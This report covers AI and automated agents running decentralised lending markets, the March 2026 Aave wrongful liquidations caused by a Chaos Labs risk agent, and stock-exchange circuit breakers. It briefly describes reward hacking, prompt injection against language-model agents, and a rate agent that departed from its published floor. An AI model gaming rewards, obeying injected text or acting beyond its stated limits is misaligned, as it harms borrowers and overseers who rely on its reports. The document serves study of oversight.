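# AI systems that manage decentralised markets, resource allocation and economic stability: how they fail and what oversight they need

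## What it means for AI to manage a market

Managing a market means making the decisions that keep it working: who may borrow and how much, which price counts as the current one, when to sell the assets of someone who cannot pay, and who gets priority when there is a shortage. Banks, exchanges and public offices have long made these decisions with the help of computers, but software now makes some of them alone. Programs on blockchains run lending markets without a bank, and companies have begun to connect large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to tools that can place orders or send payments.

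Much of this software is not AI in the current sense, and some of it follows rules that a programmer wrote out in full. The simpler systems still matter for understanding how AI would do the job, because they have handled real money under stress, and a wrong price can do the same damage whatever kind of program acts on it. But they cannot show how a language model would behave with the same powers.

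### One loan from start to finish

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that can hold money and pay it out. A decentralised market runs its rules as smart contracts, with no single company executing or settling trades. The smart contracts that make up a market are called its protocol.

Suppose a woman owns 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, each worth $3,000. She needs dollars but wants to keep the ether. She deposits all 10 in a lending protocol as collateral, which others can sell if it no longer covers the loan. No lender knows her name, checks her salary or could take her to court, so the protocol lends her only part of what the collateral is worth, say up to 75%, or $22,500. She borrows $20,000 in stablecoins (tokens whose issuers aim to keep each one worth a dollar) from a pool that other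 users fund to earn interest.

Whether the loan stays safe then depends on the price of ether. A program on a blockchain cannot look up that price on the internet, so it relies on an oracle, a service that feeds outside data to the blockchain. The protocol compares the debt with a second limit, say 80% of the collateral's value. At $3,000 per ether, that limit is $24,000 and the loan is safe. If the price falls to $2,400, the collateral is worth $24,000 and the limit drops to $19,200. The $20,000 debt now exceeds the limit, which opens the loan to liquidation, the forced sale of collateral. Anyone can then repay part of the debt and take ether in return, with a bonus of perhaps 5%. Someone, almost certainly running a bot, repays $10,000 and takes ether worth $10,500. The borrower loses $500 but is back inside the limit, with $13,500 of collateral against $10,000 of debt.

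If the oracle reports $2,400 while ether is trading at $3,000, the programs carry out the same steps. The stranger pays $10,000 for 4.375 ether that would fetch $13,125 elsewhere. The borrower loses more than $3,000 on a loan that was never in danger, and she has no bank to call. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of research on connecting AI agents to blockchains, compares a blockchain transaction with a request to an online weather service. A bad answer about the weather does little harm and the user can ask again, but a completed transaction is final, so the loss can be permanent.

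Someone had to choose every number in this example except the price (the 75%, 80% and 5%), as well as which oracle to trust. In many protocols, the holders of a voting token make these choices. If the limits are too loose, ether may fall to $1,900 before anyone liquidates the loan. The collateral then no longer covers the debt, and the pool's depositors bear the loss. If the limits are too strict, few people will borrow. The right values also change as prices become more volatile or buyers become scarcer, and votes take time, which is the argument for letting software adjust them.

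### The system changes what it reads next

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides a financial agent into four layers, which take in data, reason about them, form a strategy, and execute it under some form of control. In the lending example, the software would read prices and trading volumes, estimate how far ether could fall in a day, decide to lower the 80% limit to 78%, and write the new limit into the protocol.

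The last step feeds back into the first. Suppose ether is at $2,550, so the same borrower's collateral is worth $25,500. At 80% her limit is $20,400 and her loan stands. If the software lowers the threshold to 78%, her limit falls to $19,890 and a stranger can liquidate her collateral, although the price has not moved. If thousands of borrowers are in her position, liquidators acquire a lot of ether and sell it. The price dips, the oracle reports the dip, and the software treats it as evidence of a more dangerous market, although its own action helped cause it. It may well tighten the threshold again. Unlike a weather forecast, the software's decisions affect what it predicts, so a model's record of accurate predictions is weak evidence of how it will perform once it has control.

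Ordinary lending has a slower version of this loop. Biased decisions generate new data, which then shape later decisions. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists this among the risks of poor data. For example, a lender whose model turns down everyone in one district never finds out who there would have repaid.

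### How much authority, and over whom

At the lowest level of authority, the software advises and a person decides. One regional bank in the Financial Stability Board's case studies has a model that raises an alert when a small business shows early signs of cash trouble. In 2022 the bank identified over 95% of bad small-business loans at least three months before repayment trouble began, and more than 80% of the borrowers it had flagged as at risk avoided default. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those firms would have recovered anyway.

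At the next level of autonomy, the software acts by itself within limits that people have set. The standard example in trading is the smart order router, which picks the exchange for each piece of a large order. The Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, describes the limits on such systems in *AI in Trading* (2026), a review based on discussions with its members. Separate controls outside the AI component cap price, order size and total exposure before the model's output reaches the market. Even if the model picks the wrong exchange, these controls stop it from sending an order above the cap.

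At the highest degree, the software sets terms for other people. The clearest case is a risk agent, automated software with authority to change a protocol's risk settings. Like the order router, it usually has limits, and it might be able to move a setting by only a few points at a time. It differs from the router because a bad risk setting affects every borrower in the market, including people who have never heard of the software, while a bad routing decision costs the firm that owns the router, or that firm's client. Algithami's classification of blockchain agents runs from read-only analysis, through drafting transactions and executing them under delegated powers, to signing them autonomously and working in groups of agents. The scale is useful for describing how much of a transaction the software handles, but it doesn't cover whose terms the transaction changes.

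These degrees can be hard to tell apart in practice. Another bank in the Financial Stability Board's case studies runs an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and drafts rules to catch them. The bank's analysts approve every rule before it takes effect, so formally the agent only advises, but it has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Whether the analysts still decide depends on how often they reject a rule, so the Financial Stability Board suggests that firms investigate staff who repeatedly approve an agent's recommendations without changes.

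### Fixed rules, trial and error, language models

The liquidation program in the loan example runs on fixed rules, so anyone who can read code can work out beforehand what it will do at any price. Many lenders add a statistical model, which uses past cases to estimate a number such as the chance of default, and then apply a fixed rule to that number.

Reinforcement learning works differently. The programmer specifies a reward, and the program tries actions and repeats what has paid off. In the simplest form of Q-learning, a common method of this type, the program keeps a score for each action and updates it after each try:

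new score = old score + α × (payoff − old score)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the latest result counts. If "keep the investment" has a score of 10, the investment fails and pays nothing, and α is 0.1, the score drops to 9. After enough failures, "sell" has the higher score and the program sells. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, used Q-learning programs as investors in a simulated mutual fund, each choosing whether to keep its shares or cash them in. Nobody writes a rule for when such a program should sell; it decides using scores that depend on what happened during its training.

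A language-model agent is a system that uses a large language model to choose and carry out actions such as payments or trades. Anand and colleagues also tested such agents as investors in the same simulated fund. They gave the model a written description of the situation and had it reason to a decision. It had no history of payoffs and relied only on the prompt and its original training. Identical models with identical instructions sometimes reached different conclusions about what the other investors would do. This variability is a concern on a blockchain, which executes whatever instruction it receives exactly and permanently.

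The type of system does not determine how much authority it has. The liquidation program contains no AI, yet it can sell a stranger's property without anyone's approval. A state-of-the-art language model may be allowed only to draft memos.

### How far adoption has gone

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, gives the broadest recent figures. Its survey respondents included 203 financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions. Of these firms, 52% reported that they were actively adopting agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. The share was 57% among the technology companies and 45% among the traditional institutions. The 52% includes 29% that were still running pilots. Only 23% had got further, or about 80 companies if every firm answered the question. Reuters'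 *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) carried the 52% figure in the same story as the Financial Stability Board's June report, so readers may see it wrongly attributed to the board.

The figure is also weak evidence about markets, because it covers agentic AI used for any purpose. Four of the five most common uses of AI in the survey were back-office work, and process automation was the most common at 79%. According to Reuters, financial firms already use agentic systems for fraud detection, customer service and back-office functions.

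The Financial Stability Board found "little evidence at present" that firms use generative AI, the type that includes language models, for fully autonomous trading, though some are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare orders. The finding appears in a consultation text dated 10 June 2026, which also proposes 12 practices for firms. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) gave October as the expected month of the final version. The board cites the Financial Markets Standards Board's February review for this finding, so the two documents amount to roughly one piece of evidence. That evidence comes from practitioners, whose firms have some interest in appearing well supervised, but it is still the best available account of what happens on trading desks. According to that account, AI mostly supplies inputs such as price forecasts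 to larger automated systems, and human traders can intervene.

The review found no fully autonomous AI in trading, even for lower-risk work. According to the Financial Stability Board, financial institutions in general often start using AI in non-critical operations and extend it as they grow comfortable. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents serving as supervised assistants and constrained modules. This forecast seems plausible, but it comes from a conceptual paper.

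Anand and colleagues cite a much higher estimate, from a 2025 report by Foucault and co-authors, that algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60–70% of share trading by volume in the United States and other major markets. Algorithmic trading is any trading in which a program places the orders, so this figure doesn't measure the share of trades that AI agents decide on. A typical program splits a big order into slices over the day so that the average price stays close to the market average. It may use a machine-learning forecast of volume but do all the splitting and timing by fixed rules. Gong separates algorithmic finance, machine-learning finance and agentic finance by how much of the work the software does, from a single rule or prediction up to every step from information to action. Most of what firms call AI in trading belongs to the first two categories.

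### Five ways to fail

The loan can illustrate each failure that recurs in the cases. The simplest is a wrong input or setting. If the oracle reports $2,400 when the price is $3,000, or someone enters 70% instead of 80%, every program runs correctly but uses the wrong number.

A system with accurate data can still fail if its objective is wrong. Suppose a reinforcement-learning program sets the borrowing limit and is rewarded for the interest that the pool earns. Higher limits mean more loans and more interest, so in a long calm spell it will learn to raise them, because its training data contain no crash in which high limits led to losses. The Financial Stability Board lists a related problem, reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that raises its score without achieving what its designers intended.

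Manipulation requires an attacker. Someone who can move the price on a small exchange, and knows that the oracle reads that exchange, can trigger liquidations at will and collect the bonus. Language-model agents introduce a new vulnerability, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where the model will read it and the model treats the text as an instruction. Agents that are easily fooled are at particular risk on blockchains because, as Algithami points out, pending transactions are often visible to everyone before they take effect, and some traders profit by trading ahead of them.

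Many systems acting alike can do harm even when each works as its owner intended. One liquidator selling 4 ether does not move the price, but when ten thousand bots follow the same rule at the same threshold, their sales lower the price enough that the next group of borrowers can be liquidated too. The Financial Stability Board has a similar concern about firms that rely on the same models and data. Testing any one system in isolation would not reveal the problem.

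The fifth failure is not stopping in time, which often determines how much money is lost to the other four. A wrong price can empty a market if it lasts an hour, though it is only a nuisance if it lasts ten seconds. Markets have several ways to stop: circuit breakers, which slow or halt trading automatically at a measured limit; kill switches, which cut off one trader or program; and, on some protocols, guardians, a small group of keyholders who can freeze parts of the system in an emergency. All of them depend on a person or rule recognising the trouble while there is still money left to protect. An AI agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, according to the Financial Stability Board, and an error can enter at any of them. Stopping can also cause losses, since a freeze that covers deposits prevents a borrower from adding the collateral that would have saved her loan.

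## Aave's automated risk agent and the wrongful liquidations of March 2026

Aave is the largest decentralised lending market. It held over $24 billion in April 2026 (Okoth, 2026, *Chaos Labs Wanted to Replace Chainlink on Aave*). The Aave DAO, made up of the holders of Aave's voting token, hires outside firms to run the market. In early 2026 Chaos Labs was the main risk manager, a second risk firm, LlamaRisk, reviewed its decisions, and BGD Labs maintained the code. Chaos Labs also ran several risk agents, which changed Aave's settings without a vote on each change. On 10 March 2026 a new agent made its first change. Within two minutes, liquidators had seized collateral from 34 accounts whose loans were sound at the market price.

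### A cap on the price of staked ether

The collateral was wstETH, a token that represents staked ether, which is ether locked up to help secure the Ethereum blockchain in return for rewards. The service Lido stakes ether for its users and gives them a token called stETH. wstETH is a repackaged version of stETH that gains value as the rewards build up, and by March 2026 one wstETH was worth about 1.2288 stETH. Aave prices wstETH in dollars by multiplying that exchange rate by the price of ether.

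Anyone who could inflate the exchange rate could borrow against value that doesn't exist. One way is to donate assets to the contract behind a token, so that each token suddenly has more behind it. BGD Labs therefore designed a price cap, the Correlated Asset Price Oracle (CAPO), which limits how fast the rate that Aave uses can rise:

maximum rate = snapshot ratio + growth per second × (time now − snapshot time)

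The snapshot ratio is the exchange rate at an earlier date, called the snapshot time. Growth per second is the snapshot ratio times a yearly growth limit, divided by the number of seconds in a year. Aave uses the market rate or the maximum, whichever is lower. The snapshot is normally at least a week old, which makes it harder for someone to get a briefly inflated rate into it.

The cap on a token's exchange rate loosens over time if nobody refreshes the snapshot used to calculate it. In July 2025, Chaos Labs used this problem to argue for automation in *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*. The cap for wstETH allowed growth of 9.68% a year, but in the proposal's example the actual rate had grown by only 3.1%. The gap kept widening until an attacker could have raised the rate by as much as 9% before reaching the cap. Chaos Labs proposed that software take a new snapshot,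 usually about once a month. LlamaRisk supported the proposal, and the token holders approved it.

### Half an update

The final authorisation took effect on the morning of 10 March, and the agent acted about two hours later, at 11:46 UTC. Rekt's *Aave*, an anonymous article on a site that chronicles crypto losses, reports that a Chaos Labs engine calculated and submitted new settings. An execution layer called the Agent Hub picked them up and applied them one block later, within seconds, with no human review. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs had built that layer to check every change against limits set on the blockchain, according to their proposal *Chaos Risk Agents*.

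According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026), the engine calculated that the snapshot ratio should rise from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier. This was a 6.1% increase, but the contract allows at most 3% every three days, to stop a compromised operator from raising the cap at will. The ratio therefore rose only to 1.1919. The snapshot time had no such limit, so it was still set to seven days earlier, as planned.

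| | Intended update | Update that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ratio | 1.2282 | 1.1919 |
| Snapshot time | 7 days earlier | 7 days earlier |
| Resulting cap | about 1.230 | 1.1939 |
| Market rate | about 1.2288 | about 1.2288 |

(The intended cap is a calculation from the growth limit that Chaos Labs' figures imply, just under 9% a year.)

The contract now held a rate that wstETH had passed long before, paired with a date from the previous week. Seven days of permitted growth added only 0.002 to that rate, so the cap was about 2.85% below the market rate. Aave used the cap because it was the lower of the two.

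The smaller ratio would have been harmless if it had been paired with a date more than about four months back, because the cap, at the same growth limit, would then have stayed above the market rate. Rejecting the whole update would also have worked, because the old snapshot, though stale, kept the cap well above the price. The 3% limit restricted the ratio as intended, but this turned a correct pair of numbers into a wrong one. It also limited the change in a setting rather than the change in price, which was what mattered to borrowers. Under the limit Chaos Labs had first proposed, 5% every 14 days, the same mistake would still have made the price about 0.9% too low.

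### Why 2.85% was enough

Aave measures the safety of a loan by its health factor:

health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold ÷ debt

Liquidators can act once the health factor falls below 1. The borrower in the earlier example, with $30,000 of ether, an 80% threshold and a $20,000 debt, started at 1.2, so an error of 2.85% would not have endangered her loan.

The borrowers affected on 10 March were much closer to liquidation. For example, an account might hold 100 wstETH against a debt of 114 ether, with a liquidation threshold of 95%. At the true rate of 1.2288, the collateral is worth 122.88 ether and the health factor is 122.88 × 0.95 ÷ 114 = 1.024. At 1.1939, the collateral counts as 119.39 ether and the health factor falls to 0.995, so anyone may liquidate the loan.

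Borrowers ran such thin margins because Aave's E-Mode allows larger loans when the collateral and the debt normally move together, as wstETH and ether do. If ether crashes, the collateral and the debt both lose value, so the health factor barely moves. Many borrowers use E-Mode to loop, which means they borrow ether against wstETH, convert it into more wstETH, deposit that and borrow again. This earns them staking rewards on a much larger holding. The main sudden risk to them is a shift in the exchange rate between wstETH and ether, which is the number the agent had just changed.

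Suppose a liquidator repays 50 ether. At the capped rate, with E-Mode's 1% bonus, he receives 42.3 wstETH, which is worth almost 52 ether on the open market. About 0.5 ether of his gain comes from the bonus and about 1.5 from the wrong price.

### Two minutes of liquidations, four hours of wrong prices

LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) reports that Aave's price for wstETH fell from $2,534.76 to $2,462.77 in one block, while the price of ether did not change. Liquidators then carried out 47 liquidations, 20 on Aave's Core market and 27 on Prime, a separate market that *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* lists as sharing the same wstETH feed. The liquidations had ended by 11:48, after liquidators repaid about $26.6 million of debt and took about $27.6 million of wstETH.

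LlamaRisk says it detected the liquidations within minutes, but people could not have responded fast enough to save the 34 accounts. At 13:13 Chaos Labs confirmed that it had paused updates from all its risk agents, which guarded against another bad update but did not correct the one already in force. The firms also cut the limit on borrowing wstETH to one token so that nobody could borrow large amounts at the wrong price. A manual correction restored the price just before 15:54, after 4 hours and 8 minutes.

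The liquidators gained about 499 ether, of which 116 came from bonuses and 382 from getting wstETH for less than it was worth. Borrowers lost slightly more, about 512 ether, because Aave takes a fee out of each bonus. LlamaRisk put the borrowers' loss at $1.03 million. Aave's depositors lost nothing, since every liquidated loan had more than enough collateral behind it.

Part of the money came back through an auction for position in the block. Other traders could see the agent's update before it took effect, and one of them bid for the place directly behind it. Under the auction's default rules, 90% of the value, about 141 ether, went back to the address that had sent the update, which belonged to the automation service that Aave used. The next day TokenLogic (2026), in *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, proposed that the Aave treasury refund the borrowers in full, with an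 allowance of 513.19 ether. BGD Labs then persuaded another trader to return 41.62 ether, which cut the treasury's expected net cost to 316.94 ether. One participant in the discussion supported the refund but wanted the responsible firm to repay the treasury. He called the arrangement a moral hazard, arguing that contractors have no financial reason to test properly if the treasury always pays for their mistakes.

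### The agent that cut rates under stress

Three weeks before the liquidations, LlamaRisk had complained about another of Chaos Labs' agents, one that set interest rates. Rates on Aave depend on utilisation, the share of a pool's deposits that borrowers have taken out:

utilisation = amount borrowed ÷ amount supplied

At 85%, depositors could still withdraw 15% of the pool between them. Close to 100% they have to wait until somebody repays or deposits, which is what makes a run dangerous (Aave had one in April 2026). Aave therefore charges a two-slope rate. Up to a target utilisation the rate climbs gently to a level called slope 1. Above the target it climbs steeply, to give borrowers a reason to repay:

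rate above target = slope 1 + slope 2 × (utilisation − target) ÷ (100% − target)

For ether on Aave's Core market, the target was 92% and slope 1 was 2.35%. Slope 2 had been fixed at 20% until an agent took it over, starting from 8%. Under the fixed slope a big withdrawal made rates leap at once, and Chaos Labs' *Introducing the Aave Slope2 Risk Oracle* warns that such leaps often set off cascades of borrowers unwinding their positions. The agent was meant to start low and raise slope 2 for as long as utilisation stayed above target:

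new slope 2 = old slope 2 × exp(k × overshoot × time elapsed)

Here the overshoot is the fraction in the previous formula, and k is a constant that sets the speed. Below the target, slope 2 would decay again.

The first real test came in February 2026. LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) compares the agent's behaviour with the published description. Utilisation passed 92% on the morning of 6 February. Six hours later, with utilisation at 95.42%, the agent made its first change, lowering slope 2 from 8% to 6.5%. The borrowing rate was then 5.13%. The formula gives 5.77% with slope 2 left at 8%, and 10.9% under the old fixed slope. Fourteen hours passed before slope 2 went up, and it never rose above 9.75% during this first spike.

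A worse squeeze followed on 14 February, when a single address withdrew 69,378 ether, worth about $139 million. By then slope 2 had fallen to 6.73%. Utilisation reached 99.85%, which left almost nothing to withdraw, yet the highest rate the formula could produce was 9.18%, compared with 22.45% under the old slope. The agent took 43 hours to react to this second spike. Slope 2 stayed below 8%, which LlamaRisk had understood to be its floor, for 125 consecutive hours.

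Chaos Labs replied that 8% was a starting value and that it had lowered slope 2 deliberately. Staking rewards were falling and new stakers faced a queue of more than 60 days. It argued that high rates in those conditions would have driven loopers to unwind together and made the stress worse. In support, it noted that more than 600,000 ether left the pool from 2 February on, but debt shrank by only about 340,000 and the pool made no losses.

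LlamaRisk has the stronger argument about the floor, because the published text said that the agent would begin in each market at its minimum value, and in this market it began at 8%. The economic question remains open, because nobody can test what a steeper slope would have done in February. However, Chaos Labs' case for low rates fits poorly with its own recommendation of 16 February to raise the same slope manually from 8% to 14% on another blockchain (Chaos Labs, 2026), although conditions there may have been different.

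It is also unclear who or what made the cut, because in the same reply Chaos Labs attributes its choices both to deliberate stewardship and to a policy derived by its algorithm. The safety limits don't explain the slow response either, since they allowed the agent to move slope 2 by up to four percentage points every eight hours. Before the launch, LlamaRisk, commenting on *Chaos Labs Risk Stewards*, had doubted that this would be fast enough in a crisis. None of the increases reached even 2.5 points, and the agent once went 97 hours without a change. Chaos Labs attributed the long gaps to a threshold in its software that skips small adjustments. Nobody outside the company could check this, and another forum participant asked for a dated record of every internal setting during the episode.

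### LlamaRisk's criticisms and Chaos Labs' defence

In its reply to the *Post-Mortem*, LlamaRisk argued that the failure was predictable because the 3% limit was a fixed, public property of the contract. Running the update on a copy of the blockchain, or comparing the new cap with the market rate, would have exposed the problem before release. This argument is hard to rebut, since the comparison takes one line of arithmetic. LlamaRisk also objected that it could see what arrived on the blockchain but not the code that produced it.

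LlamaRisk wanted the power to co-sign important changes before they took effect. It also wanted an independent, published review before any new agent received authority, to examine what would happen if the agent made the most extreme change its limits allowed. The worst-case review seems the stronger idea, because it works even when the agent's code is secret. From the contract and its limits alone, a reviewer could find that an agent allowed to change the ratio slightly and choose any date could put the cap below the market. Chaos Labs described its agents as making hundreds of changes a month across more than 250 markets, and a person co-signing at that rate may soon be approving changes without reading them. Co-signing only changes to mission-critical settings, as LlamaRisk proposed, would make the load more realistic.

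LlamaRisk was not neutral, because it competed with Chaos Labs and later took over its work. In its 2025 review of the price-cap proposal, it noted that a cap set too low would undervalue collateral and reduce borrowing power, but it did not mention liquidation. LlamaRisk also endorsed the execution framework in its comment on *Chaos Risk Agents*, after private discussions with Chaos Labs. *AGRS (Risk Stewards) migration to Risk Agents* records that two security firms audited the agent contracts and a third checked the migration proposal's set-up. On 10 March the contracts did what their code specified, and the fault lay in how the off-chain engine used them.

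Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the operator but denied that the core design was flawed. In its follow-up to the *Post-Mortem*, it argued that its systems had carried out thousands of updates without incident and that the price cap had worked for about two years. It also argued that the circumstances were unusual because the snapshot for wstETH was more than a year old. With regular updates, it said, the 6.1% gap could not have arisen, since the rate moves by less than 0.1% a week.

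That record, though, came from other agents and from a cap that no agent had yet adjusted. This agent had never made an update. A stale snapshot was also foreseeable, since Chaos Labs gave stale snapshots as its reason for building the agent and used wstETH as the example in its 2025 proposal. Rekt adds that the engine had apparently submitted a similar mismatched update about a month earlier, when the agent was not yet connected and could not carry it out. This claim is second-hand and comes from an anonymous writer, but if it is true, Chaos Labs had a warning in its own logs.

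The company promised that when the ratio could not reach its target in one step, the software would calculate a date to match the ratio it could reach. The software would also not send any update that put the cap below the current rate plus a margin for growth. If catching up would take too many automatic steps, people would intervene.

Chaos Labs resisted one suggestion from the forum, a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations after an abnormal fall in the reported rate. It said the cap must be able to sit below the reported rate to reject a manipulated one. This is a fair objection to a pause that triggers whenever the cap limits the rate. It is much weaker against a test run when someone changes the cap's settings, because refusing a bad update leaves the old cap in place. Chaos Labs' promised check is a test of that kind, but it would run in the company's software. When it replied,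 the firm was still discussing extra on-chain safeguards with BGD Labs.

### Whether a learned model was involved

Nothing Chaos Labs published shows that a model trained on data made either decision. The price-cap proposal calls its software "autonomous agents", but the method it describes uses formulas and statistics. The agent reads the snapshot ratio for a chosen date from the token's contract and calculates the growth limit from recent yields. The published rule for interest rates is an exponential formula with a few constants. Because the code is closed, outsiders cannot rule out a learned component in the engine.

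The March error can be explained without reference to language models. The engine correctly estimated the ratio at 1.2282, and a more capable model producing the same number would have run into the same limit. The case is therefore good evidence about letting software change other people's loan terms, and about limits that cover only one of two linked numbers, but not about language models.

### What Aave changed

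Chaos Labs announced in April 2026 that it was leaving Aave. Okoth attributes the departure to unsustainable economics and disagreements over how to manage risk in the protocol's next version. Under its exit plan, which set out a 30-day handover, Chaos Labs switched off the agents for interest rates, supply and borrowing limits, and one class of token prices. According to LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026), none of Chaos Labs' agents published anything after 8 April, and LlamaRisk took over managing the settings by hand, including the price-cap snapshots.

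Manual changes now need two signatures, one from LlamaRisk, which had asked for the co-signing role, and one from Aave Labs, the company that develops the protocol. Manual changes also needed two signatures in March, when Chaos Labs and BGD Labs held the keys, but the agent's updates went through a separate channel that required neither signature. Borrowers are protected from a repeat for now because no Chaos Labs agent is running. The new arrangement also has a new weakness. LlamaRisk used to be the second risk firm that checked the first. When a forum participant asked what would happen if the two signers disagreed, LlamaRisk answered that it makes the recommendations and Aave Labs reviews their technical side and security. It did not mention another firm that would check its judgement of risk.

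Token holders renewed LlamaRisk's mandate with almost no opposition in a vote that ended on 10 May. LlamaRisk will receive 3 million of Aave's own stablecoins and 5,000 AAVE tokens over a year. Automation is due to return under the plan, with new agents for rates, limits and the price cap, built on infrastructure from the oracle company Chainlink. The DAO would share control of the agents, and a cryptographic identifier would let outsiders verify the off-chain logic. This would address the complaint about secret code, but it would not by itself catch a mistake like the one in March, because outsiders could use the identifier to confirm which program ran but not whether its output was safe. The published plan does not list a worst-case review before each new agent goes live.

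People were still setting at least some rates by hand in late August, when *August 2026 - WETH Interest Rate Adjustment* (TokenLogic, 2026) proposed lowering slope 1 for ether to 2.20%. Manual control also has risks. Before the agent existed, nobody updated the wstETH snapshot for more than a year, which created the 6.1% gap that the agent tried to close in one step.

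## Circuit breakers and kill switches on stock exchanges

The wrongful liquidations on Aave on 10 March were over within two minutes, before anyone could have stepped in. Stock exchanges have dealt with this problem for longer and have built stops that act automatically. Two US failures, in 2010 and 2012, show why these are needed. Both involved programs that followed fixed rules, not AI.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

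On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading.

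At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and selling it protects the seller against a fall in share prices. The report leaves the company unnamed, but officials identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that also reprints the report's summary. The company used a program with a single rule, which took no account of price or time:

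contracts to sell = 9% × contracts traded in the previous minute

Each minute, the program would sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the minute before, so it would sell 1,800 after a minute in which 20,000 changed hands, and 9,000 if volume jumped to 100,000. The rule makes sense as long as high volume means that many people want to buy. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and seldom hold more than 3,000 or 4,000 contracts. They first bought about 3,300 contracts, some of them from the fund, and then started selling too. With few other buyers around, they sold to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts among themselves and others, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. As volume rose, the fund's program sold faster.

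By 2:45:28 open buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The control is meant to break up a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. FIA, the futures industry's association, explains that new orders can arrive during the pause and the exchange can match them with the queued stop-loss orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

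Nobody had identified the selling program, let alone fixed it, and it ran until about 2:51. It had sold some 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold roughly 40,000 afterwards, into a rising market. Its selling did little visible harm once there were buyers again.

It is harder to say how much the pause helped, since buyers might have come back anyway. According to FIA, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting in the market stayed much lower than before. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere, but it was not a neutral judge because it owns the exchange that used the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short another time. The official explanation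 of the fall was also incomplete. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, both on the day of the fall and on other days. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the fall is still disputed.

Individual shares fared worse than the index. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy had programmed their software to pause after a sudden move so that staff could check the data, and these pauses all came at about the same time. Some firms switched to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their staff could follow only some of the shares. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and some shares traded at a penny. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at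 least 60% away from their earlier levels.

The exchange's single pause, which stopped buyers and sellers together and let orders collect, seems to have helped. Dozens of simultaneous pauses by individual firms made things worse. When a firm pauses its own software, it removes only its own orders, and everyone else can go on selling. A kill switch on one firm's AI system works the same way.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

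Knight Capital, a broker with about a tenth of all US share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because a technician missed one server. The SEC set out the details in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

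In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code used the same on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and no one checked his work. On the morning of 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders. From 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion by mistake.

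From about 8 a.m. Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Once trading began, senior staff noticed a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not display that limit, and Knight had not linked the limit to the router. The unwanted positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes, so an automatic stop at $2 million could have acted almost immediately.

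Knight's staff could see that something was wrong, but they tried to diagnose the fault before stopping the router, which kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

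Knight had a smaller accident less than a year earlier, in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others could also send mistaken orders. The 2012 losses brought it close to bankruptcy, and the SEC fined it $12 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported.

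### The controls now in force

The broadest US circuit breaker stops share trading on all exchanges for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, the market closes for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of a normal session. During the flash crash of May 2010, the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones, which fell slightly less than that. Today's 7% rule would probably have halted the market that afternoon.

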